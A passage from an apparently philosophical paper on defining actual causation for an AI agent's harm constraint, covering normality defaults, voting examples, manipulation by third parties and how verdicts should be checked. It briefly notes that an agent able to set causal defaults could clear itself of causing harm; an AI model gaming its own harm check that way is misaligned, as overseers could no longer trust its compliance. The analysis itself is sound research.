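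The same problem arises for any event that a crime depends on. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) points out that a criminal would not have committed his crime if he had never been born, yet nobody counts his birth as a cause of it. The paper gives every variable a default value and counts only departures from the defaults as causes. In its example of a fire, the defaults are that oxygen is present and no match is struck, so only striking the match is a cause. If power is on by default, the supplier is cleared. But an agent that could set the defaults could clear itself in the same way, by making its valve open by default.

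The ordering rule allows an ordering or a list of defaults, as long as the agent doesn't choose it. A regulator could declare that a town normally has power and that a valve is normally shut while somebody is in the room, but it would still have to decide which kind of norm prevails. Halpern and Hitchcock list frequency, moral rules, institutional policies, and norms of proper functioning, which apply to things like hearts and spark plugs. In the storeroom, frequency and the site's policy may conflict, and the norm of proper functioning depends on what the valve is for.

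The parts rule has a further problem if the checker uses the updated definition. Halpern takes an example from Livengood in which candidate A gets 17 votes, B gets 2 and C gets none. Under the updated definition, even a vote for B is a cause of A's victory. If eight of A's supporters had voted for C, A would have led C by 9 to 8, and switching one vote from B to C would have produced a tie. If the candidates were three policies and A were harmful, an agent that voted for B would breach the constraint despite voting against A. Under the modified definition, a vote for B is not even part of a cause. Eight of A's supporters could have defeated A by voting for B, so AC3 excludes any set that adds a vote for B to those eight. If seven or fewer of them change sides, A wins however B's two supporters vote.

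People can also deliberately make the agent a cause. Suppose its colleague resolves to open her valve whenever the agent switches on the corridor lamp. The agent switches it on, she opens her valve and the worker is poisoned. Switching on the lamp is then a but-for cause of the poisoning, so the agent breaches the constraint by doing something otherwise harmless. Du and Chen simulated 600 attacks of this kind, in which a malicious party did harm only because an innocent one had acted. The innocent party's degree of responsibility was 1 every time, but their system never classed that party as culpable, because culpability also requires the accused to have breached a registered duty.

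None of the seven rules includes such a duty test. A harm constraint needs one, or at least an exception for other people's voluntary acts. But a duty test will miss some cases. Du and Chen prove that if parties who follow the rules can make honest mistakes, no standard based only on the parties' own recorded conduct can both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch every wrong result that caused harm.

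### Where the four views still disagree

The refraining rule depends on which alternatives were possible, and views differ on who or what decides this. Halpern and Hitchcock leave the choice to the modeller, who must defend it. Other philosophers want a criterion of serious possibilities, while McDonald thinks causal claims are relative to a set of possibilities. An agreed criterion of seriousness that does not depend on human interests would count strongly against her relativism. A harm constraint does not need such a criterion if somebody lists the available acts in advance, but that would not settle the philosophical question.

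Halpern also thinks that a definition of causation needs normality, whereas McDonald hopes that her condition on partially mediating variables makes it unnecessary. The electricity supplier case shows that adding variables cannot replace normality for but-for causes. Defenders of her view could still exclude a town without power as not a serious possibility, or accept that the supplier is a cause and leave it to the law to excuse it. Researchers could help by asking people separately whether the supplier caused the theft and whether it is to blame. If people deny only the blame, normality may belong in the constraint and not in the definition of causation.

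How many models a verdict should depend on is partly a mathematical question. Gallow wants every correct model that contains the cause and the effect to give the same answer. McDonald finds it unclear why disagreement between models is a problem, and thinks it matters mainly for theories that rely on a single model. If a theory uses a whole class of models, their disagreements affect only how it reaches the final verdict. A theorem specifying which added variables can change a verdict would narrow the dispute, because someone checking a verdict could then build one model with all the variables that matter. Under the modified definition, single causes already remain causes in every conservative extension, so the theorem is needed mainly for parts of causes.

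Finally, the views differ on whether the agent should write the model. One could test this by giving the same incidents, with known causes, to three groups. In the first, the agent would write the model and an opponent would attack it. In the second, a checker would apply fixed conditions of aptness, and in the third, an outsider would fix the variables beforehand. The experimenters would count missed breaches, false accusations and the time each method took. Du and Chen's published collection of more than 1,000 simulated incidents could serve as a start. It covers only harms that happen at a definite moment, so it could not show how the methods handle gradual harms, such as a valve that leaks a little gas every day for years.
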